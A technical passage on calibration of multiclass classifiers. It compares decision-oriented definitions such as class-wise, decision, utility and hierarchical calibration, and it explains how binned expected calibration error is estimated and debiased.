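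The usual order is easier to defend as a ranking of how much work each definition takes to check, as Valdenegro-Toro also suggests. According to Resin and colleagues, one reliability diagram, a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, is enough to check confidence calibration. Class-wise calibration takes one for each class. Those $K$ diagrams do not replace the one for confidence, because even when class-wise calibration holds, predictions with a confidence of one half or less still have to be checked.

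## Choosing a definition from the decisions the probabilities will serve

People often act on a probability that is not the highest in the vector. In the earlier example from Kumar and colleagues, the patient has probabilities of 0.5 for a benign tumour, 0.1 for an aggressive cancer and 0.4 for other conditions. Suppose that treating the aggressive cancer carries a loss of 10, counting side effects and money, whether or not the patient has it, and that leaving this cancer untreated carries a loss of 60. Without treatment, the expected loss is $0.1 \times 60 = 6$, which is less than 10, so the doctor does not treat. Treatment has the lower expected loss only when the probability of the aggressive cancer exceeds 10/60, or about 17%.

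Now suppose that among the patients who receive this vector, half have a benign tumour but 25% have the aggressive cancer. The top probability is right, so the classifier can be both confidence-calibrated and top-label-calibrated. But not treating these patients costs $0.25 \times 60 = 15$ each on average, while treating them would have cost 10, so the doctor has chosen the wrong action. A hospital that budgeted 6 per patient will also pay 2.5 times what it planned.

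Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with an autonomous vehicle. One classifier assigns an image probabilities of 0.9 for "no creature", 0.1 for "person" and 0 for "animal". Another assigns 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Both have a confidence of 0.9 in the same class, so a check of confidence doesn't distinguish them. But pedestrians and animals behave differently, so the car should respond differently depending on which may be ahead.

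### Why whole-vector calibration gets every expected cost right

Let $\ell(k,a)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the true class is $k$, and let $\delta$ be any rule that picks an action from the probability vector. For cases with the vector $q$, the cost computed from the vector is $\sum_k q_k\,\ell(k,\delta(q))$. Their actual average cost is

$$E[\ell(Y,\delta(f(X))) \mid f(X)=q] = \sum_{k=1}^K P(Y=k \mid f(X)=q)\,\ell(k,\delta(q)).$$

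With whole-vector calibration, $P(Y=k \mid f(X)=q) = q_k$, so the two costs are equal for every vector. Averaging over the vectors gives

$$E[\ell(Y,\delta(f(X)))] = E\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^K f_k(X)\,\ell(k,\delta(f(X)))\Bigr].$$

The rule $\delta$ doesn't have to be sensible, and there can be any number of actions. The action with the lowest computed loss also has the lowest actual average loss for that vector. No rule that uses only the vector can do better than choosing this action, though a rule that also uses the patient's age might.

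Conversely, a classifier whose probabilities give the correct average loss for every loss function and every decision rule must have whole-vector calibration. For any class $k$ and vector $q$, suppose a rule takes one action when the classifier predicts $q$ and another action otherwise. The first action has loss 1 if the true class is $k$ and 0 otherwise, and the second always has loss 0. The computed and actual average losses then agree only if class $k$ has frequency $q_k$ among the cases with prediction $q$.

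Calibration matters when one forecast serves many people, because each can then apply their own decision threshold as if the forecast were the true probability. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. The best policy for that person is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone planning a garden party or setting a sprinkler has different losses and therefore a different threshold.

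Testing whole-vector calibration can take exponentially many cases, but some users don't need all of it. The doctor's decision in the first example depends on only one entry of the vector, so class-wise calibration is enough.

### Sets of classes

Many decisions depend on whether the true class belongs to some set. Gopalan and colleagues consider a user who wants to know whether an image shows an animal when the only animal classes are cats and dogs. The natural forecast is the sum of those two probabilities, but class-wise calibration does not guarantee that the sum is reliable. The example below is a classifier that has two classes besides cat and dog and outputs four probability vectors equally often.

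| Predicted (cat, dog, car, ship) | True frequencies | Predicted "cat or dog" | True "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each class is calibrated on its own. The forecast for cats, for example, is 0.3 in the first two rows, where their average frequency is $(0.4+0.2)/2 = 0.3$, and 0.1 in the last two, where it is $(0.0+0.2)/2 = 0.1$. The same calculation works for the other three classes. But every forecast for "cat or dog" is off by 0.2. Someone who kept the images with a "cat or dog" forecast of at least 0.3 would keep the middle two rows, where 20% are cats or dogs, and discard the last, where 40% are.

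The average forecast still matches the overall frequency, at 0.4, because class-wise calibration makes the average probability of each class equal to that class's frequency. The problem cannot arise with three classes, since any two of them are the complement of the third.

If the user knows the set in advance, it is easy to add up the probabilities of its classes and check the sum as a two-class forecast. Vaicenavicius and colleagues did this for whole partitions of the classes. For example, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups and checked the probabilities of the groups. Checking is harder when the sets are unknown, because ten classes can be split into a set and its complement in 511 ways, and a hundred classes in about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

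### Weighted calibration

The weight functions from the previous section also give a way to measure error. For any family $W$ of them with values between $-1$ and 1, Gopalan and colleagues define the weighted calibration error as

$$\mathrm{CE}_W = \sup_{w \in W} \left| E\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^K w_k(f(X))\,\bigl(Y_k - f_k(X)\bigr)\Bigr] \right|.$$

Each $w$ is a test function, and the error is the largest discrepancy over all tests in the family. In the example above, the class-wise tests all give zero. Another test gives cats and dogs the same weight and the other classes zero weight. The shared weight is $+1$ when the forecast for "cat or dog" is 0.6 or 0.2, which is too low, and $-1$ when it is 0.4, which is too high. This test gives $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, the average gap.

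Gopalan and Hu picture this by drawing a fake label for each case at random, using the predicted probabilities. The classifier is calibrated if the pairs of prediction and fake label have the same distribution as the pairs of prediction and real label. A test function is one way of trying to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Using fewer tests gives a weaker definition, which usually takes less data or computing time to check. In practice, the choice of definition depends on which tests correspond to decisions that somebody will make.

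### Decision calibration

For a particular rule and cost function, the actual cost minus the computed cost is

$$\sum_a \sum_{k=1}^K \ell(k,a)\; E\bigl[(Y_k - f_k(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{\delta(f(X))=a\}\bigr].$$

The predicted and actual average losses agree if, among all cases that receive the same action, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's frequency. This can be checked without examining each probability vector separately. A hospital that distinguishes seven diseases and chooses whether to treat has 14 averages to check, one for each disease under each action.

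Zhao and colleagues built decision calibration on this observation. In their definition, each loss function in a chosen set has a best-action rule, which picks the action with the lowest loss computed from the predicted probabilities. The classifier is decision-calibrated for the set if the computed and actual average losses agree for every pairing of a loss function in the set with one of these rules that has the same actions.

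Users in the set get two guarantees. They can predict their costs correctly, and none of them would do better by borrowing another user's rule. To see why, let $\delta$ be the best-action rule for a user's own costs and $\delta'$ another user's rule. Then

$$\text{actual}(\delta) = \text{computed}(\delta) \le \text{computed}(\delta') = \text{actual}(\delta').$$

The earlier definitions are special cases of decision calibration. Zhao and colleagues proved that confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either name a class, with the same loss for any mistake, or abstain with a fixed loss. Class-wise calibration corresponds to users who act on one class at a time, with their own losses for false positives and false negatives, and whole-vector calibration corresponds to all users.

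The second guarantee compares only rules in the set, so a rule outside the set can still have a lower loss. In the earlier example, two equally common types of patient both received a confidence of 0.6, but the diagnosis was right for 20% of one type and 100% of the other. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.5, the computed expected loss of accepting a diagnosis is 0.4, so the user accepts them all and does incur an average loss of 0.4. Abstaining whenever the classifier predicts the first disease would reduce the average loss to 0.25. Confidence calibration allows this gap because its guarantee does not cover rules that depend on the predicted class in this way.

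#### One known decision

If the actions and losses are known, one test per action is enough. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) asked whether a cautious user should then simply act on the forecasts.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a predicted cancer probability of 0.08 and half have 0.16, so none reaches the treatment threshold of 17%. The true rates in the two halves are 0.24 and 0. The average prediction and the overall rate are both 0.12, so the predictions pass the single test, and treating no one costs 7.2 per patient, as computed. Treating only the first half would cost 5. But a doctor who knows only that the predictions passed can't tell this, because the true rates could equally be 0 and 0.24, or exactly as predicted.

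Kiyani and colleagues proved that acting on the forecasts has the lowest worst-case expected loss in this situation. The tests fix the average outcome for each action, so acting on the forecasts has the same expected loss under every set of true rates for which the classifier passes them. The true rates could equal the forecasts, and in that case no other rule has a lower expected loss. Every other rule therefore has a worst case at least as bad. The result still holds if the classifier passes extra tests, so one classifier can serve several known users if it passes the tests for all of them.

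Without these tests, acting on the forecasts can be risky. Suppose the doctor knows only that predictions between 0.1 and 0.2 are right on average, and that half the patients in that range have a prediction of 0.12 and half have 0.20. The cautious policy is to assume a risk of 0.16 for all of them and treat nobody, for an average loss of 9.6 per patient. Treating only those with 0.20 would raise the average loss to 14.6 if all the cancers were in the other half.

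#### Any decision with a limited number of actions

A company that sells a classifier usually doesn't know its customers' costs. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider all cost functions with at most $M$ actions. The computed cost of an action is a linear function of the vector, so the regions where different actions are best have straight boundaries. The classifier passes, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if for every division of the vectors into $M$ such regions $R_1, \dots, R_M$,

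$$\sum_{a=1}^M \bigl\|\, E\bigl[(f(X)-Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in R_a\}\bigr] \bigr\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the one-hot label. The number of cases needed to check this is polynomial in $M$, $K$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

For a user who chooses among $M$ actions, decision calibration is almost as good as whole-vector calibration. If a classifier is exactly decision-calibrated, replacing each predicted vector with the average predicted vector of all cases that receive the same action produces a classifier that has whole-vector calibration and leads to the same decisions. The new classifier outputs at most $M$ different vectors.

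Zhao and colleagues repair a classifier by finding the division with the largest error, shifting the vectors in each region by that region's average error, and repeating. In theory this takes on the order of $M/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and leaves the squared loss essentially no higher than before. They tested it on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven categories, with a network that was about 90% accurate. For a hospital choosing whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much greater than the loss computed from the network's probabilities, but the two nearly matched after the repair. With 500 random loss functions and three actions, the gap between computed and actual loss shrank within about five rounds, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points.

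The ImageNet experiment used 40,000 images for the repair and 10,000 for testing. With 1,000 classes, the method still narrowed the gap, but it helped less, needed more rounds and overfitted more easily. Kull and colleagues' Dirichlet calibration also worked with ten classes but deteriorated much faster as classes were added.

The random cost functions are a poor substitute for real customers' costs. Each cost was drawn independently from a normal distribution, so confusing two breeds of dog had the same average cost as confusing a dog with a lorry. Five hundred draws are also a tiny sample of all possible cost functions, and the worst possible function could be much worse than any of those drawn. The skin-lesion result for treatment decisions is more persuasive because its costs came from medical knowledge, but it covers only one decision.

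### The difficulty of finding the worst decision

A modest sample is enough to check every decision with two actions, but the computation may take too long. Each such decision makes a straight cut through the space of vectors, and an auditor has to find a cut with a large error on either side. Gopalan and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as the well-known learning theory problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels better than chance when some straight cut does so. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of refuting random logical formulas, no algorithm with running time polynomial in $K$ can reliably find a violation when $K$ is large, even if one exists with an error close to 1/3.

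Zhao and colleagues get around this in practice by softening the boundaries and searching with gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to find the worst cut. Any large error that the search finds on fresh data is real, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the classifier is decision-calibrated. A user with one known decision doesn't need this search.

Checking decision calibration also takes less data when users choose their actions at random in a way that favors lower losses. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, describe outcomes by $m$ features (with one-hot labels, $m$ is the number of classes). If users always take the action with the lowest computed loss, the check needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ cases. If they instead choose each action with a probability that falls exponentially as its computed loss rises,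 the number of cases depends on the number of actions and the accuracy required, but not on $m$. An auditor still has to search for the worst loss function.

#### Projected smooth calibration

Gopalan and colleagues replace the sharp cuts with gradual ones. In their projected smooth calibration, the test functions have the form

$$w_k(q) = \phi_k(a_k \cdot q),$$

where $a_k$ is a list of $K$ numbers between $-1$ and 1, and $\phi_k$ is a function with values between $-1$ and 1 that never changes faster than its input. If $a_k$ is 1 for cats and dogs and 0 for everything else, then $a_k \cdot q$ is the forecast for "cat or dog". The family includes such a test for every set of classes.

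If the error is small, the summed probability of every set is close, on average, to some perfectly calibrated forecast for that set. However, the calibrated forecasts for different sets may be inconsistent, so they need not all come from one calibrated vector.

The measured errors can look reassuringly low. In the four-class example, every "cat or dog" forecast is off by 0.2, but the best gradual test, which gives the 0.4 forecasts a weight 0.2 below that of the others, yields an error of only 0.02. One reason is that small changes would make the forecasts calibrated, since moving them all to 0.4 changes them by an average of 0.1. This doesn't help someone who applies a sharp threshold of 0.3 to the original forecasts.

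Checking for an error of $\alpha$ takes $K^{O(1/\alpha)}$ time and data, which is polynomial in $K$ for any fixed $\alpha$. With 1,000 classes, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a hidden constant of 1, this is $10^{30}$. For sets of at most $m$ classes, the number of cases falls to $m^{O(1/\alpha)}$, or about 1,000 for pairs under the same assumptions. Gopalan and colleagues also showed, under a standard assumption, that no method can be polynomial in both $K$ and $1/\alpha$. Their paper contains no experiments, so the definition is more useful as evidence of what is possible than as a tool for a problem with 1,000 classes.

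Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties of a calibration measure: it should support simple decisions, be easy to estimate, change only slightly when the predictions change slightly, and work for more than two classes. No known measure has all four.

### Utility calibration

Hegazy and colleagues check something simpler than whether a user picks the best action, namely whether the user gets the benefit that the probabilities promised. Let $u(q,k)$, a number between $-1$ and 1, be the benefit to a user who sees the vector $q$, acts on it, and then finds that the true class is $k$. The benefit computed from the vector is

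$$v(X) = \sum_{k=1}^K f_k(X)\,u(f(X),k).$$

The utility calibration error is the largest discrepancy over all intervals $I$ of computed benefit:

$$\mathrm{UC} = \sup_I \left| E\bigl[\bigl(u(f(X),Y) - v(X)\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}\{v(X) \in I\}\bigr] \right|.$$

For the cancer example, let the benefit be the negative of the cost, divided by 60. If every patient receives the vector (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and 25% have the aggressive cancer, the computed benefit is $-0.10$, the actual benefit is $-0.25$, and the error is 0.15.

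A classifier can have no utility calibration error and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose it predicts a 20% chance of the cancer when the true rate is 5%. The doctor treats, which carries a loss of 10 whether or not the patient has the cancer, so the estimated loss is correct. Not treating would have had an average loss of only 3. Decision calibration would detect this mistake, because the average prediction among treated patients is too high. Hegazy and colleagues accept this limitation and aim only to estimate utility reliably, so that users can recognise when to expect a poor result.

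They do prove two guarantees. If a user acts whenever $v(X)$ passes a threshold, no increasing transformation of $v(X)$ can reduce the average loss by more than $2\,\mathrm{UC}$, with a loss that measures how far the actual benefit falls on the wrong side of the threshold. And the average distance from $v(X)$ to a perfectly calibrated forecast of the benefit is at most

$$\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{UC}} + \mathrm{UC}.$$

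This second bound is loose. For an error of 0.02, it allows an average distance of 0.42 on a scale from $-1$ to 1.

The main advantage is that, for one known utility, the number of cases needed does not grow with the number of classes. With $n$ cases, the estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. A user who cares about "cat or dog" can set the benefit to 1 for those two classes and 0 for the others. In the four-class example, the calibration error is then 0.1, because half of the cases have a forecast of 0.4 that is too high by 0.2.

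With many possible users, the obstacle is again finding the utility with the largest error. For utilities that give each class a fixed value, a sample of roughly $K$ cases, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the desired accuracy, is enough to estimate all their errors accurately at once. But finding the largest of these errors is computationally hard in general. Hegazy and colleagues instead draw 1,500 utilities at random and plot the distribution of their errors.

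They tested a Vision Transformer on ImageNet before and after several kinds of recalibration. One measure was the largest utility error over two groups of utilities, those for single classes and those for having the true class among the top few. It fell from 0.124 for the original network to 0.022, the lowest result, after recalibration with a method that corrects one utility at a time. That method had an advantage because it was designed to reduce this measure. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the probabilities, had the lowest binned class-wise error, but its utility error of 0.054 was the highest of the five recalibrated versions. The random utilities don't favor the method that corrects one utility at a time, and the ranking of methods still depended on the kind of utility. Vector scaling, which rescales the raw score of each class separately, was the best method when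 benefits depended on the rank of the true class and the worst when each class had a fixed value, so a recalibration method that suits one user may be a bad choice for another.

#### Classes arranged in a tree

Errors can also cancel within a single utility. Suppose a classifier gives bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia, asthma and bronchitis a probability of 25% each, and the true frequencies are 25%, 50%, 12.5% and 12.5%. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia relies on a probability that happens to be correct because two errors cancel. The classifier underestimates the chance of any pneumonia (1/2 instead of 3/4) and overestimates the bacterial share of pneumonia (1/2 instead of 1/3), but $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75 \times 1/3$.

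Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, measure these errors separately. They place the classes at the ends of a tree, here with one branching point between pneumonia and the other diseases and another within each group. At a branching point $b$ above the true class, let $D_b$ be the change in expected benefit, still computed from the predicted probabilities, when one learns which branch the true class is on. Elsewhere $D_b$ is zero. These changes add up exactly to the gap between actual and computed benefit, and the hierarchical error is the largest one on average:

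$$\mathrm{HUC} = \sup_{b,\,I} \left| E\bigl[D_b\,\mathbf{1}\{v(X) \in I\}\bigr] \right|.$$

With a benefit of 1 for bacterial pneumonia and 0 otherwise, the average change is $+0.125$ at the top of the tree and $-0.125$ within pneumonia. These changes cancel, so the ordinary utility error is 0, but the hierarchical error is 0.125. In general, the ordinary error is at most the hierarchical error times the number of branching points that affect the utility, and whole-vector calibration makes both errors zero.

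In a simulation with eight classes, Futami and colleagues found that repairing the ordinary utility error left the hierarchical error in place, while repairing the errors at the branching points reduced both. They also tested the repairs with six kinds of classifier on records of seriously ill hospital patients with five possible outcomes. The average utility error fell from 0.167 to 0.039 with the ordinary repair and to 0.036 with the hierarchical one, a very small difference. The hierarchical repair needed more updates, but applying another recalibration method first greatly reduced the number.

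Their finite-sample guarantee is too loose to certify errors of this size. With nine utilities, four branching points and 10,000 cases, its margin at 95% confidence is about 0.23. The hierarchical version adds little for a user with one fixed utility, but it helps developers find which part of the tree to repair, and it helps users who stop at a coarse answer such as "pneumonia".

### Matching the definition to the use

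To choose between two classifiers, a user still needs a proper loss. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers users who decide whether to flag a case as class $j$, for every class and every threshold $t$. Suppose a false alarm costs $t$ and a miss costs $1-t$, so that flagging is best when the probability is at least $t$. If the true class is $y$ and each threshold has weight $1/t$, the total cost over all these users is

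$$\sum_{j \ne y} \int_0^{f_j} t \cdot \frac{1}{t}\,dt + \int_{f_y}^1 (1-t)\cdot\frac{1}{t}\,dt = (1-f_y) + (-\ln f_y - 1 + f_y) = -\ln f_y.$$

This is exactly the log-loss. A classifier with a lower log-loss therefore serves this mix of users better, although it may serve some of them worse. The Brier score corresponds to another mix of the same users, but the multiclass version of binned ECE corresponds to no such mix.

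To choose a definition, a user can list the possible actions, the loss from each action under each class, and which of these may change later. The table gives the weakest definition that is enough for each use. The rows for the reject option and the rare-class alarm apply when the threshold may change. If the threshold is fixed, the predictions only have to be right on average on each side of it.

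| Use | What has to be right | Weakest sufficient definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option: a person takes over when confidence is low, and all errors cost the same | The error rate among accepted cases | Confidence calibration |
| Named diagnosis: the user sees one class and its probability | The accuracy for each predicted class and confidence | Top-label calibration |
| Rare-class alarm: the user acts when one class passes a threshold | The probability of that class | Class-wise calibration, for that class only |
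| Unequal costs, with known actions | The average vector among cases that receive each action | Decision calibration for that decision |
| Forecasting the cost of a fixed policy | The actual cost at each level of computed cost | Utility calibration for that cost |
| Sets of classes known in advance | The summed probability of each set | Two-class calibration of each sum |
| Sets of classes chosen later | The summed probability of every set, approximately | Projected smooth calibration |
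| Unknown future users with at most $M$ actions | The average vector in each region, for every division into $M$ regions | Decision calibration for all decisions with $M$ actions |
| Unknown future users without any limit | Every vector | Whole-vector calibration |

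## Measuring calibration error with bins

A neural network rarely gives two cases exactly the same probability, so a test set usually has only one outcome for each value. The standard method groups similar probabilities into bins and compares the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the binned expected calibration error (ECE).

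### The procedure

The calculation needs labelled cases that the developers used neither to train nor to recalibrate the classifier. It has four steps:

1. Give each case a score and an outcome. The score is the probability under test, and the outcome is 1 if the event it refers to happened and 0 if it didn't.
2. Sort the cases into bins by score.
3. In each bin, calculate the average score and the share of outcomes that are 1.
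4. Multiply the absolute gap between these two numbers by the bin's share of the cases, and add up the results.

The versions for the different definitions vary in the score, the outcome and the cases that may share a bin.

| Version | Score | Outcome is 1 if | Separate set of bins for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Confidence | the predicted class is right | no one: all cases share the bins |
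| Top-label | Confidence | the predicted class is right | each predicted class |
| Class-wise | Probability of class $j$ | the case belongs to class $j$ | each class $j$, with all cases in every set |

Let $n$ be the number of cases and $m$ the number of bins. For confidence, let $n_b$ be the number of cases in bin $b$, $\bar s_b$ their average confidence and $\bar z_b$ their accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{confidence}} = \sum_{b=1}^{m} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar z_b - \bar s_b\bigr|.$$

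The top-label version first splits the cases by predicted class $l$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{top-label}} = \sum_{l=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{m} \frac{n_{l,b}}{n}\,\bigl|\bar z_{l,b} - \bar s_{l,b}\bigr|.$$

For the class-wise version, let $n_{j,b}$ be the number of cases whose probability for class $j$ falls in bin $b$. Let $\bar p_{j,b}$ be the average of those probabilities and $\bar y_{j,b}$ the share of those cases that belong to class $j$. Then

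$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{class-wise}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{m} \frac{n_{j,b}}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_{j,b} - \bar p_{j,b}\bigr|.$$

The factor $1/K$ accounts for every case appearing $K$ times, once for each class, whereas in the top-label version each case appears only once. Kull and colleagues, who introduced the name "classwise-ECE", mix up the indices in their printed formula, using $j$ for the bins in the sum but for the classes in the frequencies and average predictions.

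Here is a confidence ECE for 1,000 made-up cases.

| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.014 |

The ECE is 0.027. The top bin has the smallest gap but contributes half of the total, because it holds most of the cases.

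These bins have equal widths, which Nixon and colleagues criticise because modern networks are usually very confident, so one or two bins typically determine most of the ECE. The alternative is to sort the cases by score and divide them into groups of equal size. When Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 50 bins, the rankings changed much less with equal-count bins than with equal-width ones. With either method, the choice of bins may depend on the predictions but not on the labels.

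### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction, along with the diagonal on which a calibrated classifier would lie. Points below the diagonal mean that the predictions are too high. The direction is easy to confuse. Kull and colleagues, for example, write that a network "over-estimates" a class whose observed frequency is above the prediction in every bin, although the predictions for that class are too low.

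Lane recommends placing each marker at the bin's average prediction. Many authors place it at the middle of the bin, which can mislead when the predictions cluster near one end. In the example, the top bin has an average prediction of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93, so it is slightly overconfident, but a marker at the bin's midpoint of 0.90 would make it look underconfident.

Lane's own diagram also has error bars of one standard error, roughly $\sqrt{\bar z_b(1-\bar z_b)/n_b}$. For the three bins above, the standard errors are 0.050, 0.033 and 0.010. Only the top bin's gap is at least two standard errors, so the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than it looks from the gaps alone.

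Kull and colleagues use a small neural network on a three-class problem to show why each class needs its own diagram. The network's confidence diagram has only small gaps, but in the class-wise diagrams, low probabilities for the first class are too low, while those between 0.2 and 0.5 for the other two classes are too high. These errors largely cancel in the confidence diagram.

### How bins hide error

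Errors can also cancel inside a single bin. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.62 for 100 cases, of which 72 are correct, and 0.68 for another 100, of which 58 are correct. If these are the true rates, each prediction is off by 0.10. But a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 contains all 200 cases. Their average confidence is 0.65 and 130 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.65, so the measured gap is zero.

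With unlimited data, binning can only lower the error. Kumar and colleagues prove this for every exponent $p \ge 1$ with Jensen's inequality, which also implies that the confidence error is at most the top-label error. For the same reason, splitting bins can raise the binned error but never lower it. Going from 10 equal-width bins to 20 splits each bin in two, but going from 10 to 15 moves some of the boundaries and can lower the error.

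Kumar and colleagues also show that any fixed set of bins can greatly underestimate the calibration error. For any bins chosen in advance, and any classifier whose output varies continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, there is a population of cases with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

For example, suppose there are ten equal-width bins and all the predictions are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. The predictions between 0.49 and 0.50 average 0.495. If the outcome is always 1 for the lowest 49.5% of them and always 0 for the rest, the bin's frequency is also 0.495. The same can be done between 0.50 and 0.51, with outcome 1 for the lowest 50.5%. Both bins then have zero measured calibration error, but the true frequency for every prediction is 0 or 1, so each prediction is off by about a half. Narrower bins would reveal this classifier's error, but the same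 construction on a smaller scale would hide the error from them too.

Real classifiers are unlikely to behave like this, since the true frequency would have to jump between 0 and 1 within a tiny range of predictions. If the frequency changes gradually, narrow bins miss little of the calibration error. Kumar and colleagues object that nobody can verify this assumption in practice. A large binned error, measured on enough data, therefore shows that a classifier is miscalibrated, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is calibrated.

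In "Verified Uncertainty Calibration" (2019), Kumar, Liang and Ma tested how much error ordinary bins miss. They used 20,000 images to recalibrate the confidence of VGG16, an image network that classified 64.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. They used another 5,000 images to choose equal-count bins and 25,000 to measure the error, with $p = 2$. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins.

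Part of such an increase can come from noise. If the variance of a single outcome, $r(1-r)$, averages 0.15, an uncorrected estimate with 100 bins and 25,000 images would be about $\sqrt{100 \times 0.15/25{,}000} \approx 0.024$ even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Kumar and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the images, but resampling does not remove this upward bias. Only the part of the increase that noise would not explain is evidence of calibration error that fewer bins had hidden.

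### How chance creates error

Suppose 100 cases each have a predicted probability of 0.5, which is also their true probability. The number of positive outcomes has a standard deviation of 5 and differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so the expected gap between the prediction and the observed frequency is about 0.04 even though the predictions are perfect. Because ECE uses absolute values, bins with more positive outcomes than predicted don't offset bins with fewer.

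In a bin of $n_b$ cases with true frequency $r$ and correct predictions, the expected gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,r(1-r)}{\pi\, n_b}}.$$

For 10,000 cases with true probabilities near 0.5, this gives an ECE of about 0.015 with 15 equal-count bins, 0.04 with 100 bins and 0.12 with 1,000. With true probabilities near 0.95, the values are a little less than half as large. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and an ECE of 0.027, a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same average confidences would have an expected ECE of about 0.014.

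ECE can be too low when bins are wide, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, and too high when bins are narrow, because each bin has few cases and chance variation counts as error. A single ECE value is not enough to tell which effect is larger. Reporting the number and kind of bins, the number of cases in each, and the ECE that chance alone would produce is more informative.

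### Removing the noise from the squared error

For squared gaps, the bias from noise has a simple form, and one can subtract it. Suppose a classifier outputs only $B$ different values. Let $n_s$ be the number of test cases with output $s$, let $r_s$ be their true frequency and let $\hat y_s$ be the observed one. The usual estimate of the squared calibration error is

$$\sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\,(s - \hat y_s)^2.$$

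The observed frequency varies around $r_s$ with variance $r_s(1-r_s)/n_s$, so the expected squared gap is too large by exactly that amount:

$$E\bigl[(s-\hat y_s)^2\bigr] = (s-r_s)^2 + \frac{r_s(1-r_s)}{n_s}.$$

The true frequency $r_s$ is unknown, and putting $\hat y_s$ in its place gives a slightly low estimate of the variance, because

$$E\bigl[\hat y_s(1-\hat y_s)\bigr] = \frac{n_s-1}{n_s}\,r_s(1-r_s).$$

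Dividing by $n_s - 1$ instead of $n_s$ corrects for this. The debiased estimator is therefore

$$\sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\left[(s-\hat y_s)^2 - \frac{\hat y_s(1-\hat y_s)}{n_s-1}\right].$$

It comes from meteorology, where Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker published it in 2012.

With each bin's average confidence in place of $s$, the correction lowers the squared error in the three-bin example from 0.00095 to 0.00042, and its square root from 0.031 to 0.020. The middle bin contributes a small negative amount because its gap is smaller than chance would typically produce. Setting such negative terms to zero would bring back part of the bias, because they balance the positive terms that chance produces in other bins.

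#### Why the debiased estimator needs fewer cases

Kumar and colleagues showed that the correction also reduces the number of cases needed. In the uncorrected estimate, each output adds a bias of

$$\frac{n_s}{n}\cdot\frac{r_s(1-r_s)}{n_s} = \frac{r_s(1-r_s)}{n}.$$

These biases are all positive, so their sum over $B$ outputs is on the order of $B/n$. If the true squared error is $\mathcal{E}^2$, the bias is small relative to it only when $n$ is well above $B/\mathcal{E}^2$.

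After the correction, each output still contributes a random error of order $1/n$, but this error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. Many of the $B$ independent errors therefore cancel, and their sum is typically about $\sqrt{B}/n$, so $n$ only needs to be well above $\sqrt{B}/\mathcal{E}^2$.

With 100 outputs and a calibration error of 0.02, the two formulas give 250,000 and 25,000 cases, if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is that the estimated squared error will probably be within 50% of the true one, provided that each output has a probability of at least $1/(2B)$. Equal-count bins approximately ensure this, but equal-width bins may not.

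On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated a network with 10 or 100 bins per class, then estimated its class-wise calibration error from samples of various sizes. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the results with the error on all 7,000 test images. The debiased estimates were much closer to that value, especially with small samples or many bins.

The correction removes noise but cannot recover errors that cancelled inside a bin. For a classifier with continuous outputs, it therefore estimates only the binned error, which is a lower bound on the true error. If a classifier outputs a limited set of values, each value can have its own bin, and the binned error then equals the true error. Kumar and colleagues designed their recalibration method to produce such a classifier.

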